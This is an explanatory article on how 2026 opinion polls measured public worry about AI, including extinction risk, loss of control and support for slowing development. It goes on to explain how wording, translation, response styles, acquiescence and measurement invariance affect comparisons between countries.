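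The polls differ in method as well as wording. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed a panel recruited at random (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Public First questioned people online for the news outlet Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts an answer that some respondents volunteered, which suggests that they spoke to an interviewer. In March, Quinnipiac had reached 1,397 adults by dialling random telephone numbers (eMarketer, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026).

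The table gives the main question from each poll in shortened form, including CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and two daily questions that YouGov asked Britons.

| Poll | Interviews | Sample and mode | Question and answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | 10 September | British adults, online | Is AI ending all human life a "realistic or unrealistic prospect"? | – |
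| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (from no risk to "almost certain") | 63% at least moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
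| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults, online and by telephone | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| YouGov, Britain | 25 September | British adults, online | How much confidence do you have in AI companies to control their models and prevent their use for hacking? | – |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults, probably by telephone | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? (very, somewhat, not so, not at all) | 73% very or somewhat |

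The published margins of error are not comparable. AP-NORC reports 2.9 percentage points and Public First's poll for Politico reports 2.2, although AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people. The formula for a simple random sample, which ignores weighting, gives about 2.1 for AP-NORC and 2.2 for Public First. AP-NORC seems to have allowed for the effect of weighting and Public First seems not to have, so the Politico poll only looks more precise.

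### Seven wordings of one fear

Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The next table compares the 73% total with answers to similar questions, some from before the warnings. "Concerned" means very or somewhat concerned.

| Opinion | Place and date | Share |
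|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | Britain, December 2025 | 75% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | US, October 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | US, spring 2026 | 45% |
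| At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 37% |
| "Almost certain" on the same question | US, September 2026 | 17% |

The 53% comes from Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*.

Most of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73%, found less than six months apart in the United States, probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, while YouGov asked Americans about AI actually ending the human race. Nine months before the warnings, YouGov had also found 75% in Britain with a question close to Quinnipiac's. Britons and Americans had answered almost identically when Deltapoll asked them about AI's dangers in 2023, so Quinnipiac might well have found a figure near 73% in the United States that winter too.

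The 63% majority in the Politico poll includes the 26% who chose "moderate", the largest of its three groups. Without them, the total falls to 37%, short of a majority. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and "almost certain" is also ambiguous, since respondents could have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or that it almost certainly has the power to.

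News outlets overstated the emotion in these answers. Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes them as afraid, but Politico's respondents had judged the size of a risk, not described a feeling. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reported Quinnipiac's 73% as fear, though nearly half of that group were only "somewhat concerned".

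YouGov's question of 10 September, published as *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), asked Britons whether this possibility was realistic or unrealistic. The answers are hard to interpret because someone who puts the chance at 5% could choose either one, depending on whether they take "realistic" to mean that something could happen or that it probably will.

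### Misuse or machines acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% gave no opinion. If the sample was about as large as in March, the 19-point lead has a margin of error of roughly six points after weighting, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error alone.

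Quinnipiac's question made people choose which danger they put first. Two separate worry questions would have been less informative about this, because many people give the same answer to both. In Deltapoll's 2023 survey, 69% of Americans were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and 63% about loss of control. At least 32% were therefore worried about both, and the totals don't show which of the two those people feared more.

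A forced choice also reduces the effect of response style. When the questions are separate, a person who calls every danger "very worrying" raises both totals, but in a forced choice they can add to only one. The tendency to agree with statements doesn't favour either option.

Comparing the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls shows how much question format matters. In the CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, published twelve days later, only a third chose autonomous agents. These findings are compatible, because many people can worry about agents and still worry more about criminals or hostile governments.

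So the 33% is not the share of Americans who worry about loss of control. At least 25% of adults (73 + 52 − 100) chose human misuse but were also concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some may have been thinking of misuse in both answers, and others may have feared both dangers.

The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm, but the result shows only that more Americans put misuse first. Suppose the 52% who chose misuse rate their worry about it at 6 out of 10 and about agents at 5, while the 33% who chose agents rate misuse at 4 and agents at 10. Across both groups, average worry would be 5.2 for misuse and 6.9 for agents, even though more people chose misuse.

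Misuse also had the advantage of being the broader category, since it includes war, surveillance, scams and fake videos as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In YouGov's open-ended UK interviews in May 2026, 32% of interviewees raised misuse and online harms, a topic that covered fraud, crime and deepfakes. Some Americans who chose "humans" in September may have had the same things in mind. If Quinnipiac had asked about terrorists using AI instead, the gap might have been smaller, or more people might even have chosen the agents.

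The two options can also describe the same event. A criminal might launch an agent and let it choose its own victims, or a company might run a careless test that an agent escapes from. Respondents who hold people responsible for what their machines do may have chosen "humans" in both cases.

On 25 September, YouGov's British question, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), combined the two dangers that Quinnipiac had separated. It measured confidence in companies' ability both to control their models and to prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question. Someone who trusts the companies to control their models but not to stop hackers has no accurate answer to give, and the result can't show which problem caused any lack of confidence.

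A better survey would ask people to rate each danger and then choose between them. The ratings would show how strong the worry was, and the choice would show which danger worried people more when they had rated both the same. It would also reverse the order of the two options for half the sample, in case people favour the first or last one they hear.

### The importance of human control

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This figure measures how many people consider the goal important, not how many worry that it will fail. Most people would say that safe drinking water is extremely important, including those who drink tap water every day without worrying. Importance depends mainly on how bad failure would be, while worry also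 depends on how likely failure seems.

Democrats and Republicans agree more on the need for human control of AI than on how dangerous AI is. In AP-NORC's results, similar shares of each party called human control a high priority, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews between 18 and 21 September, shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

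The question about importance is still useful for comparing priorities, because respondents didn't rate everything as highly important. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control, but only about half of adults gave high importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Reuters/Ipsos found a similar preference when it asked people to choose which mattered more for the United States. 73% chose safe and responsible development, and 23% chose keeping a lead over other countries.

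AP-NORC's 64% doesn't measure worry about loss of control either, since people can think AI is developing too fast for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

### Slowing AI down

The September polls give very different impressions of how many Americans want to slow AI down.

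| What respondents supported or believed | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac | 86% |
| Companies should slow down, or stop until someone can evaluate safety | Quinnipiac | 77% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 64% |
| Slowing development would be a good thing | Reuters/Ipsos | 55% |
| AI is "good enough" and development should pause | Politico | 48% |
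| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | Quinnipiac | 30% |

Differences in the options offered may explain why 48% supported a pause in Politico's poll but only 30% supported stopping in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 47% chose to slow down. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, which 31% preferred, so those who wanted slower development had no matching option and may have chosen the pause. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's question also described today's AI as "good enough", which could appeal to people who like current AI and see no need for more.

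The 86% is not necessarily more convincing than the support for safety testing in Deltapoll's survey, even though Quinnipiac mentioned slower development. Slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly. For the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop, it was an extra reason to say yes. A question that mentioned higher prices or taxes would have been a harder test of support.

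### Whether worry rose

Most of the September results can't show whether the warnings had any effect, because the pollsters had not asked the same questions before. Two American questions do have earlier results. The margins in this table assume that each pollster's two samples had similar margins of error.

| Repeated question | Earlier | September 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
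| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% | −2 | ±4.7 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% | +3 | ±4.2 |

Neither change is larger than its margin of error. Quinnipiac's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. If opinion had not changed, two Reuters/Ipsos polls would still differ by three points or more about one time in six.

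Reuters described the 39% as the highest result since polling on the question began in March, but this is weaker evidence of a rise than it sounds. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question every month, September's result was the seventh, and the latest of seven results would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion had not changed.

Two polls would each need about 2,000 respondents, even before weighting, to bring the margin of error on the change between them down to three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise, each would need about 4,100.

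The repeated questions are also poorly suited to detecting the effect of these warnings. Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives, and Reuters/Ipsos asked about the impact AI was already having. A person could become much more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing either answer. The polls therefore give little sign of a sudden change in general opinion about AI, but they do not show whether worry about loss of control rose.

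Comparing answers to different questions would be even more misleading. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The seven-point gap between that figure and September's 73% does not show that concern fell, because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival.

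Compared with earlier polls, AP-NORC's 64% also looks less like a reaction to the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov found 71% in May. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Excluding those respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%, so AP-NORC's result could be the lower of the two.

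The partisan gap on this subject may have widened. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two polls differed in wording and sampling, so the change could only be confirmed if one of the pollsters repeated its poll.

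### An earlier decline in opinion

The clearest rises in American worry came before September, so the public was already more pessimistic about AI when the warnings came. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, more than twice the margin of error. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

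YouGov drew a more dramatic conclusion in September, describing American concerns as "rising quickly" and Britons as "increasingly worried". Both descriptions may be right about the longer trend. But the British figure of 75% dates from December 2025, so even a clear increase since then could have happened at any point in the following nine months. Ipsos also reported in September that British anxiety about technology was at a record level, but its finding covers technology in general, so social media or online fraud could be responsible as well as AI.

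People have kept using AI despite greater worry. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used it every week, and that Britons' concerns were mainly about privacy and trust.

### What a news event can change

At first, a warning can affect only people who hear about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If the three-point rise was real and came entirely from this group, opinion within the group moved by about 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.69).

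About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products look more powerful. A new warning from a company's head may make that quarter suspicious rather than afraid.

Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not measure its effect, because those already worried about AI are probably more likely to read about it. A pollster could instead interview the same people before and after an event. If their two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for a change would shrink by about 45%, from 4.2 points to 2.3 for Reuters/Ipsos, and a three-point rise would exceed it.

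Past warnings had no consistent effect. YouGov found that Britons' first thoughts about AI were almost unchanged in the week of the 2023 Summit. But the share of Britons who chose AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in the poll that YouGov published soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement. ChatGPT was released during the 15 months between those polls, so the rise can't all be attributed to the statement. The share of Britons who expected human extinction in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

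The September polls were taken soon after the warnings, so they can't show whether any increase in concern lasted. American concern about AI ending the human race was high in spring 2023, another time of prominent warnings, but had fallen ten points by late 2024. To look for a lasting rise, an analyst could compare the average of three monthly Reuters/Ipsos polls from before the warnings with the average of three from after them. The margin of error for the difference would be about 2.4 points, so a rise from 36% to 39% would be good evidence of a lasting change, though other news in those months could have contributed to it.

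## Why percentages from different countries are hard to compare

Pollsters who survey only Britain and the United States can ask nearly everyone the same questions in English. In a survey of nine or thirty countries, people read translations and use answer scales differently, and pollsters often reach them in different ways. As a result, the published percentages for two equally worried publics can differ by ten points or more.

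### Translation

In English, "worried" sounds more anxious than "concerned", but a German translator may use *besorgt* for both. If a poll asks Britons whether they are "concerned" and Germans whether they are *besorgt*, the Germans may be answering a slightly stronger question. "Control" is also hard to translate. The French word *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, so a French reader may take losing control of AI to mean weak supervision, while an English reader imagines a machine that nobody can stop.

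A survey from early 2026 suggests how much a single word can matter. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied attitudes to military AI in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each, and also asked them to rate four statements about AI's risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

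The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German. Ipsos's translators put it into English, then translated the English into the other languages. Two of the four risk statements became milder in the English translation. In German, AI "will" destroy many jobs, and uncontrolled AI development "will" be an existential threat. In English, AI is "likely to" cause unemployment and "could" pose existential threats. The remaining versions follow the English.

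| Statement | German wording | Average score in Germany | Average of the other eight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause unemployment | Stronger | 4.49 | 5.18 | −0.7 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | Stronger | 5.03 | 5.36 | −0.3 |
| We risk losing control over our lives | Same | 5.05 | 5.04 | 0.0 |
| AI will help parties manipulate voters | Same | 5.11 | 5.05 | +0.1 |

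Germans scored close to the average where the wording matched and clearly below it where the German wording was stronger. This doesn't prove that the wording lowered their scores, because Germans may really expect fewer job losses than other people do. But it would be quite a coincidence if they were unusually calm about exactly the two dangers that their questionnaire described more forcefully.

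The answer labels also differed. British and American respondents could choose "strongly agree", while the French and Italian labels mean "completely agree" and the Spanish one means "totally agree". Someone with a small reservation can agree strongly but not completely.

Survey researchers try to prevent such differences with team translation. Two translators each write a version, then discuss every place where the versions disagree with a reviewer who knows survey design, and an adjudicator settles the final wording. The team then pretests the questions on a few people in each country, who say aloud what they think each question means. If several of them take "losing control of AI" to mean that a chatbot gives rude answers, the team rewrites the question.

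Jungherr and colleagues took some of these precautions. Ipsos linguists who had not worked on the translations reviewed them, but the pretest checked only that the questionnaire ran properly, not how people understood it. If a language has no word for a term in the original question, even a careful team may have to change that question, which makes the new results harder to compare with old ones.

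Asking everyone in English would not solve the problem either, because an English questionnaire can hide real differences between countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), by the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing, reports that countries differed less when people answered in English than in their own language. In an earlier study, Harzing found that people gave more middle answers in English and more extreme answers in their own language.

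### Extreme and middle answers

People also have habits of answering, called response styles, that have little to do with the subject. The review *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight, including extreme, midpoint and "mild" styles. People with a mild style avoid both ends of the scale.

Japan is the best-documented case. Harzing found that, of respondents in 26 countries, the Japanese chose the middle of the scale most often and agreed least often. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) tallied about 5,200 high school students' answers to 57 questions on a seven-point scale.

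| Share of answers | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact middle | 30% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Either end | 23% | 22% | 23% | 26% |

*Comparability Problems of International Survey Data* (Wierzbiński and Kuźmińska, 2016) compared Japanese and Italian answers to six sets of questions. In one set of 20, Italians chose an end of the scale for 48% of the questions and the Japanese for 29%. But on a set about God and the meaning of life, the Japanese gave more extreme answers than the Italians. A country's tendency to give extreme answers can therefore depend on the questions, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every later survey.

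There is less evidence on South Korea. Tasaki and Shin (2017), in *Japanese response bias*, found that Japanese and Korean participants chose the middle of the scale more often than Americans and agreed less often, but did not differ significantly in how often they chose the ends of the scale. Che and Lee, in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans*, caution that researchers have often assumed that East Asian groups prefer the middle but have seldom demonstrated it. Response styles also seem to vary within the region. In a ten-country test described in Research Live's *Lost in translation?*, Chinese respondents gave extreme answers fairly often and Japanese respondents rarely did. Harzing, however, had found few extreme answers in China.

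Response style may have affected Pew's 2025 results, in which 55% of Japanese people and 38% of Americans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Japanese students chose the middle of seven answers more often than American students did, by nine percentage points. If the same habit applied to Pew's question, it would explain about half of the 17-point gap. This estimate is rough because Pew offered three answers instead of seven and interviewed adults, not students.

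An invented example shows how a response style changes the figures reported in the news. People in countries A and B are equally worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but many in B avoid the ends of the answer scale. A pollster asks the same question twice, once with four possible answers and once with a middle answer added.

| Answer | A, four answers | B, four answers | A, with a middle | B, with a middle |
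|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Fairly worried | 35% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Neither | – | – | 15% | 30% |
| Not very worried | 25% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Not at all worried | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| **Net worried** | **65%** | **65%** | **60%** | **50%** |

When the question offers four answers, half of the people in B who would have said "very" say "fairly" instead, and half of those who would have said "not at all" say "not very". The share who are "very worried" is then half as large in B as in A, but net worried is the same in both. If the question also offers a middle answer, some people in B move from "fairly" or "not very" to "neither", and net worried differs by ten points as well. The difference in answering style in this example is large, with 40% of people in A and 20% in B choosing one of the end answers, but it is close to the difference between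 Italians and Japanese on the set of 20 questions.

Net worried is therefore safer than "very worried" for comparing countries, especially when the question has no middle answer. If there is a middle answer, analysts can exclude the people who chose it. In the example, 71% of the remaining respondents in each country were worried. This works only if people choose the middle out of habit, because excluding those with mixed feelings discards real opinions.

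According to Harzing, offering seven answers instead of five reduced the differences between countries in how often people chose extreme and middle answers, but did not remove them. Asking people to rank items in order of preference eliminated these differences, because everyone has to use each rank once. But rankings don't measure how worried people are, so people in a very worried country and a calm one could both rank cyberattacks above loss of control.

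### The tendency to agree

YouGov measured this tendency, known as acquiescence, in Britain by randomly giving people different versions of a question about helping Ukraine. Asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% said they did. Adding "or disagree" to the question made little difference (24%). When the choices were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% said "too little". Acquiescence may not explain the whole drop of five to seven points, since the last version also offered a comfortable middle answer.

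In the same experiments, a one-sided argument had a larger effect. When asked neutrally, 20% of Britons wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, compared with 38% when the statement added that leaving would give Britain more control over who enters the country. A translation that is slightly more persuasive than the original question could therefore distort comparisons between countries more than acquiescence does.

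Researchers can measure acquiescence more directly by using opposite statements. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated an experiment in which some Americans judged a political claim and others judged its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with a claim should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. The gap was 12 percentage points on one online panel and 5 on a higher-quality one.

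If people are equally inclined to agree with both versions, the average of the two shares cancels the effect:

balanced estimate = (% who agree with the statement + % who disagree with its opposite) / 2

Suppose 60% of one group agree that humans will probably lose control of AI, and 46% of a second group disagree that humans will probably keep control. The balanced estimate is the average of the two, 53%, so the first question alone would have overstated the belief by seven points.

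In January and February 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in ten European countries whether they agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". Overall, 91% agreed (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, *Preliminary Survey Results*, 2023). The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this type of question encourages people to agree. Even without that effect, the statement would be hard to disagree with, since few people want a powerful technology managed carelessly.

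Acquiescence alone probably can't explain such a large majority. Halving the gaps that Cruz and colleagues measured gives a correction of two to six points, which would leave the figure at 85% or more. That correction comes from American questions about political claims, so it may be too small for some European countries.

The American trend on this statement is more informative because the wording stayed the same. Agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023, while "don't know" answers fell by six points and disagreement by only about two. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share who totally agreed rose by 19 points, which suggests that many people who already agreed came to agree more strongly.

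Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, varies between countries. Harzing found more of it in Southern Europe and most of Latin America than in Northern and Western Europe, and also found a good deal in India. This may help explain why Italians were more supportive of a safety institute, and Japanese people less so, in Deltapoll's 2023 survey. It is a poor explanation for why South Korea had the highest agreement with the statement on extinction, because Tasaki and Shin found that Koreans agreed with statements less readily than Americans.

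The military AI survey allows a rough check in more countries. Respondents rated two nearly opposite statements, that war is sometimes necessary to protect one's country's interests and that military force is never justified. Someone who answers consistently might give 6 to one and 2 to the other, for a total of about 8. A higher total suggests a tendency to agree with both. The table shows the totals beside the average scores for two AI risks.

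| Country | Losing control over our lives | Existential threat | Total for the two statements on war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.34 | 5.60 | 8.4 |
| France | 5.31 | 5.65 | 8.6 |
| United States | 5.27 | 5.59 | 8.7 |
| Spain | 5.19 | 5.40 | 9.1 |
| Italy | 5.12 | 4.85 | 8.8 |
| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.33 | 9.9 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 5.03 | 8.5 |
| Finland | 4.74 | 5.54 | 8.5 |
| China | 4.20 | 4.89 | 9.5 |

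Taiwan and China have the highest totals. Subtracting half the amount by which each country's total exceeds 8 from its score for losing control would widen Taiwan's gap with Britain from 0.2 points to about 0.9. This correction is crude because the statements are not exact opposites, and the version used in China leaves out the word "never", which makes it easier to agree with. Still, Taiwan's score on this risk may be close to Britain's in large part because people in Taiwan readily agree with survey statements.

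Jungherr and colleagues expected respondents who saw more risks in AI to support military AI less, but these respondents supported it slightly more. The researchers suggest that people who fear AI may want their own army to have it, or that people who take AI seriously see both its dangers and its uses. A habit of giving high ratings to everything could also have contributed, though the analysis adjusted for answers to several other questions, which should have removed part of that effect.

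Pollsters can avoid most acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by making people choose between options. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used both agreement ratings and forced choices in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, then had to choose one proposal from each pair they were shown. The proposals differed in features such as whether they put safety or innovation first.

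Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But when respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, the Chinese showed no statistically significant preference for safety, while Britons and Americans strongly preferred it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, may be part of the reason, but people can also want regulation that promotes innovation.

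### Whether a question works the same way everywhere

Statisticians can test for some of these problems when a survey asks several questions about the same thing. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying opinion:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying worry + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when worry rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer that a person with zero worry would give on average, and the error covers everything else. A question has measurement invariance if these work the same way in every country. There are three main levels:

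| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The general structure of opinion |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly worry is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average worry |

Suppose average worry is 6 out of 10 in two countries and the loading is 0.5 in both, but the intercept is 2.0 in one and 1.5 in the other. The average answers will be 5.0 and 4.5, although people are equally worried. Researchers could still compare whether worry rises with age in each country, because the loadings match, but they couldn't tell from the average answers which country is more worried.

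A single question can't be tested in this way. If a country's average answer is low, either its worry or its intercept could be low, and you can't tell which from one number. With four questions, a faulty intercept shows up as one answer out of line with the other three. The German scores on the AI risks have this kind of pattern, with two in line with other countries and two well below.

To run the test, researchers require the loadings to be equal in all countries and see how much worse the model fits the data, then do the same with the intercepts. Jungherr and colleagues did this for their six questions about military uses of AI, using a fit index on which 1 is perfect and treating a drop of more than 0.010 as a failure. Requiring equal loadings lowered the index by only 0.002, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015, so the single scale failed the scalar test. When they split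 the questions into lethal and non-lethal uses, the drop was 0.009, which just passed. They advise treating the national averages as approximate.

The paper reports no such test for the four AI risks, including loss of control. Its main analysis looks at how opinions are related within countries, for which metric invariance would be enough. But ranking nine countries by their average fear of losing control of AI relies on an untested assumption.

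Survey scales often fail tests of scalar invariance. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a test across uses of AI instead of countries. Equal loadings fit the data acceptably, but equal intercepts did so only after the researchers let two of them vary. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers political attitudes in 155 countries, cites repeated failures for well-known scales from the World Values Survey. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalyses a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions. Scalar invariance failed there too, and some places changed rank when the researchers used a scoring method that accounted for the failure.

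That method, called alignment, looks for the national averages that leave most questions comparable across countries and only a few clearly not comparable. It needs several questions, most of which must work similarly in every country. Neither alignment nor the standard tests can detect a bias that affects all the questions equally. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, they will appear half a point more worried than they are.

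*Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes to AI in 24 national samples. Leaving out the 22 of 192 components that too few people had answered in some country hardly changed the results, and the old and new results had a correlation of 0.994. But the paper warns that such checks don't establish that the questions meant the same in every language. A mistranslated question can distort both sets of results in the same way.

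### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also measure how people use a scale by asking them to rate fixed examples. These are called anchoring vignettes. A survey on AI and cybercrime might describe two people:

- Anna sometimes thinks about criminals using AI to break into bank accounts, and she has changed her passwords.
- Ben thinks about it every day and has taken his savings out of the bank.

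Respondents rate Anna's worry, Ben's worry and their own from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The table shows typical answers in three invented countries.

| Country | Anna | Ben | Themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

People in country A rate their own worry one point higher than people in country B, who rate theirs one point higher than people in country C. But people in A and B both place themselves halfway between Anna and Ben, so the gap between their ratings comes from how they use the scale. People in C use the scale the same way as people in B but place themselves level with Anna, so they really are less worried.

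The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard as Anna and Ben, and that people in every country see the same amount of worry in each description. If bank fraud is common in country B, people there may see changing a password as ordinary good sense rather than a sign of worry. The descriptions also have to be translated, and they are longer than the original question, so translation can again change the meaning.

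Vignettes would suit "very worried" questions about AI particularly well, because the dangers are unfamiliar and people have few shared standards for how much worry is a lot. But every vignette takes up interview time, and most AI polls already ask only one question about each danger. Researchers also suspect that scale habits distort national rankings on subjects other than AI. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* starts from that suspicion, because rankings of how conscientious people say they are have long puzzled psychologists.

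### Careless answers and interviewers

Opt-in panels pay people to answer surveys, so some members rush through them or lie about themselves to qualify. In August 2025, Cruz and colleagues asked two American panels the same questions, including three that checked whether people had read a short text. In one panel, 66% got all three right, compared with 41% in the other.

The weaker panel also produced a false finding. People who said they had a postgraduate degree seemed the most inclined to agree with statements, the opposite of what decades of research had found. The pattern disappeared on the better panel, where the researchers could check people's education against company records. They concluded that inattentive and dishonest respondents had caused it. The pattern persisted on the weaker panel even among people who passed every check, so removing those who fail does not fully solve the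 problem.

Both panels covered the same country in the same month, yet a simple agreement question would have shown about three points more agreement on the weaker one. If a pollster used a good panel in Germany and a poor one in Italy, the same gap could look like a difference between the countries. Random clicking, by contrast, makes countries look more alike. If 10% of respondents choose at random among four answers, two of which count as worried, a country with 70% worried will show 68%, and one with 40% will show 41%.

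Pollsters remove many bad respondents before they publish. For the military AI survey, Ipsos kept 9,000 people and excluded 1,629 who answered too fast, gave the same answer throughout or failed attention checks. In their 2023 survey, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues dropped 1,150 of the 10,500 Europeans for failing both attention checks. If the share of bad respondents who pass such checks differs between countries, it will affect the comparison, but pollsters rarely publish enough information to show whether the share differs.

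People can't click through a survey at random when an interviewer asks the questions, but they may exaggerate their worry to seem responsible, or play it down to avoid seeming foolish or critical of their government. Researchers have also expected people to agree more readily when talking to an interviewer than when answering on paper or online, but tests have only partly supported this.

Surveys often use different methods in different countries, which makes the effects of method hard to separate from those of culture. In the international surveys that Wierzbiński and Kuźmińska used, Italians spoke to an interviewer while the Japanese filled in a form alone. The Japanese gave many more "don't know" answers, and country explained between 4% and 11% of the variation. When people in both countries answered online, country explained about 1% or less. The topics differed too, and some of the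 questions about religion may have seemed strange in Japan. But the survey method probably explains part of what looked like Japanese reluctance to state an opinion.

A pollster can measure how the survey method affects answers by randomly assigning people in each country to an interviewer or a website. The experiment is expensive, and it leaves out people without internet access because every participant must be able to answer either way.

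### Comparisons that hold up better

Some international comparisons are still useful despite these problems. Chen and colleagues tested how much response style had distorted their results. They merged the seven answer options into three, so that it no longer mattered whether people chose the ends of the scale, and then also left out the middle answers. Japanese and American students differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions before the changes, on 46 after the first change and on 47 after both.

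The differences between Canadians and Americans were less robust, falling from 27 questions to 16 after either change. Their opinions were already closer, so a small difference in response style mattered more. The same is likely true of worry about AI. A response style could easily reverse a three-point gap between two countries in the middle of a ranking, but is much less likely to reverse a 25-point gap. But merging answers does not remove acquiescence or mistranslation, so even a large gap needs support from questions in another form.

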